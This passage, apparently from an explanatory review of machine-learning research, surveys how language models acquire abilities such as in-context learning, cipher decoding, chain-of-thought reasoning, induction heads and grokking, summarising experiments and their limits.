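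The version with the longer memory made the better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training therefore favoured a network that tracked something behind the data, but both the ellipse and the force fit that description, and the force, though more fundamental, wasn't the better predictor. Liu and colleagues checked their networks with probes, which show that the force is represented but not that the network would apply Newton's law to a new problem.

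Large language models are also trained on a great deal of text about Newton's law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues gave three of the leading models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a list of positions with ten true force values, and asked them to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The test was small, with five solar systems, and the prompt didn't say the numbers were forces, so it mostly shows that training on text containing the law doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it when it is relevant.

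### When the right answer is an unlikely one

If abilities come from predicting text, they may work less well where the text is improbable. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tests this. Autoregression means predicting each word from the ones before it. The paper compares language models with human bodies, which get back pain partly because the spine evolved for walking on four legs.

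The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. Internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, but other shifts are rare. The procedure is the same for all of them, so someone who has mastered one should manage the rest. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same message had a shift of 12, GPT-4 incorrectly decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

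The wrong answer is a fluent sentence, and McCoy and colleagues had a reason to expect that. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given the question is

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) \propto P(\text{question} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

For a cipher, only one answer fits the question, so the last factor shouldn't matter. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give several answers some probability, and it will favour those that are more likely as ordinary text. They claim only that a good predictor of text should behave as if it carried out this calculation, not that a model literally does so.

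GPT-4's results fit this account:

| Task | What differed | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Probability of the correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common or rare version of the rules | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a shift cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

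McCoy and colleagues said that improbable cases are harder for these models but not impossible. Better prompts can raise scores on both probable and improbable cases, but the researchers expected a gap between the two to remain as long as a model makes some errors.

Later models have had a lot of training beyond text prediction. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports several of the same tests on a preview version of o1. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks, and at first scored about as well on them as on the common versions, but it did worse on the rare versions when the researchers made some tasks harder.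 Even where the scores were equal, o1 sometimes wrote far more reasoning for the rare version. For example, it formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used many more tokens for the second letters.

*EsoLang-Bench* (early 2026) found a similar pattern in programming. It tests models on 80 problems in "esoteric" programming languages, which people invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but their top score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, in Befunge-98.

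Rarity can't be the only reason. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports that public code contains roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files and one Befunge-98 file for every million, yet models did better in Befunge-98. Esoteric languages are also awkward by design, so comparing them with Python doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. The cipher tests separate the two better because a shift of 12 is no harder than a shift of 13.

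As the second paper's title indicates, coding agents have since found a way around the problem through metaprogramming, which means writing programs that produce other programs. An agent fluent in Python can write a Python program that outputs code in the unfamiliar language. The agent may still have the weakness with unlikely text, but it can use tools to make that weakness matter less.

### Combining skills

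Most real tasks need several skills at once, and a model can't have seen every combination. Even 1,000 basic skills would give more than 8 trillion combinations of five, far more than the number of documents in any training set. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal tried to explain how models could become good at combinations missing from their data.

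They treat each piece of text as the product of several skills drawn at random from a long list. Each piece comes with fill-in-the-blank questions that test whether a reader has understood it. A model's competence at a skill is the share of questions it gets right on texts that use that skill.

Now suppose a model fails on 10% of texts. Each of those texts involves several randomly chosen skills, so the failures are spread across many skills. A few skills might have very high failure rates, but a large group can't, because too few failed texts use only skills from that group. When the overall failure rate falls, competence at most skills therefore has to rise.

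The same reasoning applies to combinations of skills. Arora and Goyal show that if a larger model halves the loss above its floor, their method guarantees the same competence at pairs of skills that it previously guaranteed at single skills. Cutting that loss to a quarter does the same for groups of four. Under the scaling laws of the time, each halving required roughly a tenfold increase in scale. In this theory, competence at combinations improves smoothly without separate training on them.

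The theory's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes, based on scaling laws, that loss on new text keeps falling as models grow. If most new text involves unfamiliar combinations of skills, a model that predicts it well must already handle those combinations. The theory therefore derives one kind of generalisation from another, without explaining how a network achieves either. It also assumes that errors on the fill-in questions fall in step with the loss, and it doesn't specify what the basic skills are.

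The assumption that each text requires a random mix of skills is probably the least realistic. Algebra often appears with proofs and rarely with recipes. If a combination of skills is rare in the data, a model can stay bad at it while its average loss keeps falling, much as GPT-4 could decode one cipher but not a similar one.

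## Which features of the training data bring an ability about?

If models acquire abilities because those abilities help with prediction, different data should produce different abilities. Researchers can rarely test this on a large language model, because each pretraining run is expensive and nobody can fully describe the text used. Instead, they mostly train small networks on artificial data and change one feature of the data at a time. Much of this work concerns in-context learning, which is puzzling because ordinary text contains few lists of worked examples.

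### An experiment with handwritten characters

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) started from some differences between natural text and a typical labelled dataset in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Words in natural text come in bursts. For example, a rare surname may appear ten times in one article and then hardly anywhere else. A few words are very common and many are rare. Many words also change meaning between texts.

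To test these features separately, they used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence had eight images, each followed by its label (a number), and then a ninth image, the query. A transformer had to predict the query's label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could store the labels in its weights, which is called in-weights learning.

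In "bursty" sequences, the network had a second way to get the answer. The query's character appeared three times among the eight pairs, so the network could find a matching image and copy its label. Another character also appeared three times, so choosing the most common label wouldn't work. In the other sequences, the characters were random, and the query usually had no match.

Both strategies give the right answer on a bursty sequence, so training accuracy can't reveal which one a network uses. Chan and colleagues therefore wrote two separate tests:

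- **In-context learning:** The sequence shows two characters that never appeared in training, with four images of each. Their labels are 0 and 1, assigned at random for each sequence, so the network can beat 50% only by reading the labels from the context.
- **In-weights learning:** The characters have their usual labels, but none of the eight matches the query. The network has to remember the label, and a guess is right about once in 1,600 tries.

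The larger the share of bursty sequences in training, the better the networks learned from context and the worse they remembered labels. The researchers then kept the share at 90% and raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which also improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. The trend continued when they rotated and mirrored the images to get 12,800 classes, though this step is a little less clean because some characters look the same after a rotation and so had more than one label.

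In-context learning also improved when each character had several possible labels, with only one used in any given sequence. The word "bank" works similarly, since it usually keeps one meaning throughout a document. More varied drawings of the same character helped as well, which surprised the researchers because the variation made the task harder. But it made memorizing labels especially hard, while matching images within a sequence still worked.

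### Common and rare items

None of these networks was good at both kinds of learning, whereas large language models can remember the capital of France and also learn a made-up word from a prompt. Chan and colleagues suspected that the difference lay in how often each item occurs. So far every character had been equally common. They now used a Zipfian distribution, in which the probability of a class depends on its rank *x*, from the most common to the rarest:

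$$p(X = x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, all classes are equally common. With $\alpha = 1$ and 12,800 classes, the most common class makes up about 10% of the data and the ten most common make up about 29%, while most classes hardly ever appear.

At $\alpha = 0$ the network learned only from context, while at high values it memorised the common labels and lost its in-context learning. At $\alpha = 1$ it did both well, memorising the ten most common characters and handling new ones from context. It did not memorise the rare characters at any setting. Word frequencies in many languages also follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of about 1. This match is suggestive, but Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may change with the training set-up.

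In-context learning depended on the architecture as well as the data. When the researchers replaced the transformer with an LSTM or a simpler recurrent network of the same size, performance never rose above chance, whatever training settings they tried.

### In-context learning can fade

These networks trained for about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks for up to 50 million steps. Every training sequence was bursty, so copying a label from the context would always have worked. In-context learning still appeared, peaked and then disappeared as the network slowly came to rely on labels stored in its weights. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the change could not be detected from the loss alone.

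Deeper networks lost the ability just as quickly. More classes slowed the decline, and so did a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1, but an exponent of 2 prevented in-context learning from appearing. A penalty on large weights worked best. At moderate strengths it seemed to stop the decline, at least for as long as the researchers trained, though those networks stored few labels or none.

Singh and colleagues think the two strategies compete for space inside the network. Wider networks, which have more room, kept their in-context learning for longer. Penalising the weights of the layers that earlier research had linked to stored facts reduced the fading, but penalising those of the attention layers didn't prevent it. The researchers guess that stored labels eventually replace in-context learning because they may allow a slightly lower loss, since attention always gives some weight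 to images that don't match.

This could matter for developers who train small models on far more text than the scaling laws recommend. At the time, nobody had documented such a loss in a large language model. Singh and colleagues suggest that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of natural language may delay it.

### Recognising a task or learning a new one

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompts or recognised tasks from its training data. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) made the best-known argument for recognition in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. One of their examples is the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 continues with "Polish".

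Real documents tend to stick to a subject and a format. A short biography, for instance, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The kind of document is therefore a hidden cause worth tracking. Xie and colleagues call it a concept, and argue that a model infers one from a prompt just as it does from a document:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

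The prediction is an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by the concept's probability given the prompt. Suppose two concepts start out equally likely, and each example in the prompt is three times as likely under the right one. The right concept has a probability of 75% after one example and almost 99% after four, so the model's predictions improve with every example.

A prompt is an unusual document, though, because biographies don't usually jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still infer the right concept if each example provides enough evidence to outweigh these unnatural jumps. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution exactly.

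They also built a dataset of 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. Each concept was a different set of probabilities for moving from one hidden state to the next. Networks trained on these documents did better when the prompt contained more or longer examples. Extra examples didn't help networks whose training data came from a single concept or contained random transitions. In-context learning also failed when prompts came from concepts missing from the training data, as expected if it only identifies concepts already learned in training.

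With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, an LSTM got 95.8% of the answers right here, compared with 84.7% for the best transformer. Recurrent networks' failure on Omniglot is therefore specific to that task or set-up, and doesn't show that only transformers can learn in context.

Chan and colleagues' networks had handled characters they had never seen, which seems to conflict with this account. A later experiment suggests that the number of different tasks in the training data decides the matter. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, defined a task as a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. The prompt gives up to 16 pairs of an input **x** and an output *y*, where

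$$y = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + \text{noise}$$

The network has to predict each output from the earlier pairs. The researchers trained networks on *M* different tasks and compared them with two ideal methods. The first knows the *M* training tasks and weights each by how well it fits the prompt, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, \mathbf{w}^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)\top}\mathbf{x}_j\big)^2\Big)$$

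This is Bayesian inference over the training tasks, and no method can achieve a lower average loss on them. The second is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any task and needs no list of known ones:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \big(\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X} + \sigma^2\mathbf{I}\big)^{-1}\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{y}$$

The rows of **X** are the inputs so far, **y** lists their outputs, and **I** is the identity matrix.

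Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the first method, excellent on familiar tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, they moved gradually towards ridge regression. The clearest change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Extra training on the same tasks made networks below this range more like the first method, but made those above it more like ridge regression and so better at new tasks.

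Networks above the threshold had a higher training loss than they would have had using the first method. They became more general by not fully minimising the loss, which one would not expect from the simple argument from prediction. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process favours simpler solutions. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because it had less capacity to memorise them.

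Ridge regression is itself a Bayesian method, but it starts by assuming that any task could come up. The result therefore shows only that the networks departed from Bayesian inference over the tasks in their data, not that they departed from Bayesian inference altogether.

The results also help explain the fading. With too few tasks, small networks first approached ridge regression and later drifted away from it. The drift began later with more tasks, and above the threshold it didn't begin during the experiment. More data can therefore make a model worse at new tasks if the extra data contain no new kinds of task.

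### What repetition does

A network may take longer to learn anything useful from diverse data. To copy a label from the context, it has to attend to only a few relevant tokens. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied how networks learn to do this.

In their simplest task, a sequence has *T* tokens, each a list of *d* random numbers, and the answer depends only on the last token. At first the network spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant token gets a share of only 1/*T*. The network has to learn where to look and also what to do with what it finds, and each is hard to learn without the other. The loss therefore barely moves for a long time and then drops sharply. If the relevant token appears *B* times in the sequence, the length of this wait is roughly proportional to

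$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{B}$$

Doubling the sequence length doubles the training time before the ability appears, and adding a second copy of the relevant token halves it. Ordinary two-layer transformers followed the same pattern, but with different exponents.

Repetition across the dataset also helped. If one token appeared in many sequences, the network learned the right answer for that token early. This taught it where to look, which made the other tokens easier to learn.

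The researchers tried both kinds of repetition on a more realistic task. The network reads a list of pairs, such as a letter and its partner, and then has to name one letter's partner. Transformers usually solve this with a mechanism called an induction head. Repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times as fast, and repetition across the dataset up to twice as fast, even when the test sequences contained no repetition. This could explain why burstiness had an effect in the Omniglot experiments, since repetition within a sequence would help networks learn matching sooner.

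Too much repetition taught the networks a shortcut that is useless when nothing repeats. When the same letter appeared several times, they could choose the most frequent partner in the list. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that repetition helps temporarily but that varied data are better in the long run. They speculate that computer code could be useful at certain points in training because its syntax is more repetitive than that of other text.

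### Why it helps to reason in steps

Language models often answer hard questions better when they are prompted to write out intermediate steps first, even though the steps add no new information about the world. This technique is called chain-of-thought prompting. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) trace the benefit to how facts are distributed across the training documents.

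Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two connections it has seen often. In general, if *A* affects *C* only through *B*, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_{B} P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

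Suppose rain causes a traffic jam 90% of the time, and a bus is late 80% of the time in a jam and 20% of the time otherwise. The chance of a late bus when it rains is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Someone can calculate this without having recorded rain and late buses together.

To test the idea, the researchers generated ten artificial worlds, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1 and influenced each other through a random network of links. They trained a small transformer on a million samples from each world. A typical sample covered only one variable and others within a few links of it. Some pairs of strongly related variables never appeared in the same sample, and the researchers tested the model on how one variable in such a pair affected the other.

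The model's estimates were much better when it generated values for other variables before answering than when it answered directly. It selected these variables without instruction, and in 70% of cases they covered every route by which the first variable could influence the second.

Two changes to the data removed the benefit. When each sample contained nearly all the variables, generating steps made almost no difference. When the samples grouped variables that were barely related, the model failed to learn reliable links it could combine, and its answers were close to the variables' overall frequencies.

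The model also did not need steps for pairs that had often appeared together, because its direct answers were already nearly perfect. Local data could even be more efficient than complete data. A model that saw all the variables together, including the test pairs, needed more than three times as much training before its direct answers were as good as the locally trained model's answers with steps.

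Locality means that related items appear together in a text, while burstiness means that the same item keeps coming back. Both are common in documents that stick to one subject. The experiment by Prystawski and colleagues explains why intermediate steps can help, but its worlds contained only simple variables, and they note that people also reason with abstract principles.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the reasoning of large models to procedural knowledge in their training data, or knowledge of how to do things. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) studies such knowledge by pretraining models only on data generated by simple algorithms. Different kinds of this data improved different reasoning skills after fine-tuning. The data contain no facts about the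 world, so the gains must come from the data's structure.

The same paper cites evidence from language models. Pretraining on code is highly effective, probably because programs are built from smaller parts nested inside one another. In one experiment, training a one-billion-parameter model on text in formal languages, which have exact artificial grammars, helped more per token than training it on natural language.

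### From toy data to web text

Most of these experiments leave out much of what makes language complicated. The Omniglot networks predicted one label per sequence, while a language model predicts every token. Raventós and colleagues could count their tasks exactly, but acknowledge it is unclear how to divide web text into tasks, let alone how to measure their diversity. Their threshold of about 16,000 tasks therefore cannot be used to estimate how many a language model needs.

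Theory has begun to cover more than one toy task at a time. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analyse a broad class of tasks in which the next token depends on a few short blocks of earlier text. They prove that in-context learning depends on the statistics of the data for these tasks. They also find that a network's random starting weights, and not only the data, can determine which of several in-context mechanisms it develops. Their main analysis uses transformers with only attention layers.

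Researchers can also vary how much text a model can see at once during training. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) examines how this affects whether a model takes information about a task from its context or stores it in its weights, and describes the question as largely unstudied.

The most direct test on real text comes from Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens from web pages, books, code and other sources. Developers usually fill each training sequence with several unrelated documents. The researchers changed which documents shared a sequence, and in one version they stopped the model from using earlier documents when predicting a later one. These are the results for sequences of 2,048 tokens:

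| Documents in each sequence | Zipf coefficient within a sequence (lower means burstier) | Accuracy with examples in the prompt | Factual questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.122 | 63.5% | 10.3% |
| Random, from one source | 2.119 | 65.0% | 11.1% |
| Related to each other | 2.107 | 70.9% | 11.3% |
| Kept separate | 2.119 | 70.5% | 11.6% |

The first three rows fit the Omniglot results, because in-context learning was better when sequences were burstier. The last row suggests another explanation, because keeping documents separate helped almost as much as grouping related ones, even though the sequences were no burstier than those from a single source. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, keeping documents separate helped more than grouping related ones.

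Zhao and colleagues think unrelated documents may simply distract the model. When they put two unrelated documents in a row with a marker between them, models trained in the usual way still gave about half their attention to the first document after reading 256 tokens of the second. Burstiness may matter less for real text than it seemed, or the differences in burstiness here may have been too small to show an effect.

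The trade-off between the two kinds of learning didn't carry over either. On Omniglot, most changes that improved in-context learning weakened the networks' memory for labels, but here the models that learned best from their prompts also answered more factual questions correctly. This may be because real text already has the kind of skewed frequencies that let the Omniglot networks do both.

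## What happens inside a network when an ability appears?

Experiments with training data can show what leads a network to acquire an ability, but not what changes inside it. Researchers study those changes by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights saved at intervals during training. The mechanism they understand best is the induction head, which lets a transformer continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

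### Induction heads

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, a few lines later, "Mrs" again. A model with an induction head will expect "Dursley" to come next. In general, after the tokens A B … A, it expects B. If we treat each word as one token, two attention heads in different layers produce this result:

- **The previous-token head**, in an earlier layer, adds a record of the preceding token to each token's numbers. The numbers for "Dursley" now include the information that "Mrs" came just before it.
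- **The induction head**, in a later layer, compares the current token, "Mrs", with these records. The match is at "Dursley", so the head gives most of its weight to that position and makes "Dursley" more likely as the next token.

This works for any A and B, even random tokens that never appeared together in training, so the heads can't be relying on a stored list of phrases. It takes two heads in succession, so an ordinary transformer with one layer can't do it.

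Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much a longer context helped each model, they subtracted its loss at the 500th token of a text from its loss at the 50th. They called this improvement in-context learning, so their use of the term covers more than picking up a task from examples.

Early in training, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens it rose to roughly 0.4, so the model gave the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The difference then stayed near that level and was about the same in small and large models. Induction heads formed during the same short period, when the loss curve also showed a visible bump.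 One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

Changes in how well the models predicted individual words fit this explanation. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at predicting the repeated name "Dursleys". They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This evidence is all correlational. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that the models might have learned a general ability to combine heads across layers at this point, which would make possible both induction heads and other useful mechanisms. They therefore ran two kinds of experiment to test for a causal link.

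In one, they changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head compares the current token with a list of numbers for each earlier token, called its key. The researchers let each head *h* mix the key at position *j* with the one before it:

$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Training sets $\alpha^h$, and the function $\sigma$ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. The mixed key already contains information about the previous token, so an induction head needs only one layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than they did without it.

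In the other experiment, they removed heads from trained models and measured what was lost. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Standard transformers also have feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. These can interact with attention, so removing a head is harder to interpret. The researchers did not remove heads from their largest models at all. They rated their strongest evidence like this:

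| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small standard models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Researchers also found induction heads in large models that did more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head matched words in a sentence to their translations in English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1", where the number 1 was the label for a month followed by a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same kind, even though the words were different. These examples make it plausible that induction heads have a wider role, but they don't show how large that role is.

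### Copying is not the same as learning a task

Later work supports the link between induction heads and copying, but not the idea that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them with "function-vector" heads, whose output represents the task itself. To identify function-vector heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming a country's capital. They then insert that average into the model as it processes a prompt whose examples have shuffled answers. If the model does better, the head must have supplied information about the task.

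In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks demonstrated by examples. Removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads had little effect, and in models with more than a billion parameters it reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models on the measure used by Olsson and colleagues, who had measured something different under the same name.

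The development of the two kinds of head may still be linked. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with public checkpoints, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that the simpler mechanism helps the network learn the more complex one.

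Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) by interfering with training. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, they excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. After 5,000 steps, the normal model completed repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the modified one with 13.3%. A third model, with the same number of tokens excluded at random, scored 93.5%, so the drop was not caused by computing the loss on fewer tokens.

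They then gave the models 34 tasks whose answers the prompt doesn't supply, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt". By the end of training, the normal model averaged 20.6% and the modified one 19.5%. When Şahin and colleagues excluded prompts that happened to contain the right answer in another example, the normal model scored 15.1% and the modified one 22.1%. The modified model learned these tasks at about the same time as the normal one, even though it had no sudden drop in loss and only one strong induction head, compared with 12 in the normal model.

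A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. Accuracy was low on many tasks and weak induction heads remained, so the experiment doesn't rule out that they help. But it shows that a network can learn to use examples without the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues observed.

Even copying doesn't depend on one component. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head weakened copying in several small open models but had little effect in GPT-2 models. Removing the feed-forward layer at the same depth did at least as much damage.

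### Grokking

When induction heads form inside a network, its results improve at the same time. In grokking, where a network suddenly starts to solve new problems long after memorising its training problems, the internal mechanism and the improvement can appear at very different times.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network solves its task, addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 positions past a full turn. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, going through the same pairs 40,000 times. It soon got every training pair right, but did badly on the others until about the 10,000th pass, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

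By then the network was adding numbers by rotating around a circle. It turns each number *a* into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and *k* is a whole number called the frequency, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. It then combines the angles of the two numbers, $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$, using identities from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

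Finally, it scores every possible answer *c* with

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. With *k* = 1, an answer that is wrong by one would still score 0.998, so a single frequency hardly separates them. This network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and an answer wrong by one would score about −2.

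The researchers checked this explanation by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They could then go back through the checkpoints and follow the mechanism as it grew, using two "progress measures":

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five frequencies remain. It falls as the rotation method becomes more accurate.
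- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are missing. Memorised answers don't depend much on any particular frequency, so this loss rises only when the network begins to rely on the rotation method.

These measures divided training into three phases. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network gradually built the rotation method, although the ordinary loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the new ones. From pass 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

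The memorised answers had been hiding the new method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes them as noise that interferes with the general method until training removes them. Weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking the weights, drove this removal. The rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so it eventually replaces memorising. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a restraint on what the network can learn). When they supplied enough training pairs, the delay disappeared, and the loss on training pairs and new ones fell together.

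One drawback of the progress measures is that the researchers had to know the finished mechanism before they could look for its beginnings. They also couldn't use the measures to predict when the jump would come, and the measures don't transfer easily to other problems. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), even modular addition and modular multiplication need different measures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same sums.

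### Attention patterns as a bottleneck

In grokking, the loss on the training data is already low when the ability appears. Often, though, a network makes no visible progress even on its training data, and then the loss suddenly drops. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied this, mainly in shallow transformers, and found that the networks were slow to learn which tokens to attend to. Attention improved during the plateau, and interfering with it changed how long the plateau lasted. This fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that the wait is longer for longer sequences.

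Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same bottleneck in language models. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. Each run had a different random seed and 154 checkpoints.

Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. In one, the model saw the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. If the final checkpoint ranked the right token first, the researchers searched for the checkpoint where the ability first appeared. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of training, moved to the earlier half if it succeeded and to the later half if it failed, and repeated this until they found it. About eight tests are enough for 154 checkpoints. The method assumes that a model keeps an ability once it has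 gained it, and the researchers checked this assumption.

The same ability appeared at very different times in different runs, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned to repeat the numbers, and larger models learned sooner on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. But most checkpoints were 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so a jump could have taken hundreds of steps.

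To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues used a form of activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a network into another. As Kendiukhov (2025) explains in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, patching can show that a component causes a behaviour. An attention head's output is the product of two things:

$$\text{output} = S\,V$$

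*S* contains the attention pattern, which is how much each token draws on each earlier one, and *V* contains the information each token gets from the earlier ones. The researchers took *S* from the first checkpoint that succeeded and put it into the checkpoint just before, which had failed. They left *V* and all the weights unchanged.

They first did this for one head at a time, then for the 16 heads that had helped most. Together, the 16 patterns recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, so the earlier checkpoint could do nearly everything the task required except attend to the right tokens. On the number task, one of the important heads attended to the previous token and another copied, much like the pair in an induction head.

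Three other tasks gave similar results: repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something. In the third task, for example, the model has to complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Before the jump, one head put a lot of weight on "John", and afterwards it put most of its weight on "Mary".

The researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they used to test them. The experiment therefore shows that better attention patterns were enough to produce the answer, but other parts of the network may also have changed. An ability could also appear at different times for different prompts of the same task. In the largest models, the sets of important heads for two such prompts overlapped by about 23% on average, compared with 5% by chance, so the prompts shared only part of their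 mechanism.

### Why supplying the pattern helps so much

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task where they did. The network reads 16 random bits and then has to output 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three particular input bits, which means it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If an output depends on bits 2, 7 and 11, and these are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0. As a formula, the task is

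$$f(x) = A x \bmod 2$$

where *A* is a 16-by-16 table with three 1s in each row to mark the relevant bits. The researchers chose *A* at random and kept it fixed during training. The network never saw it.

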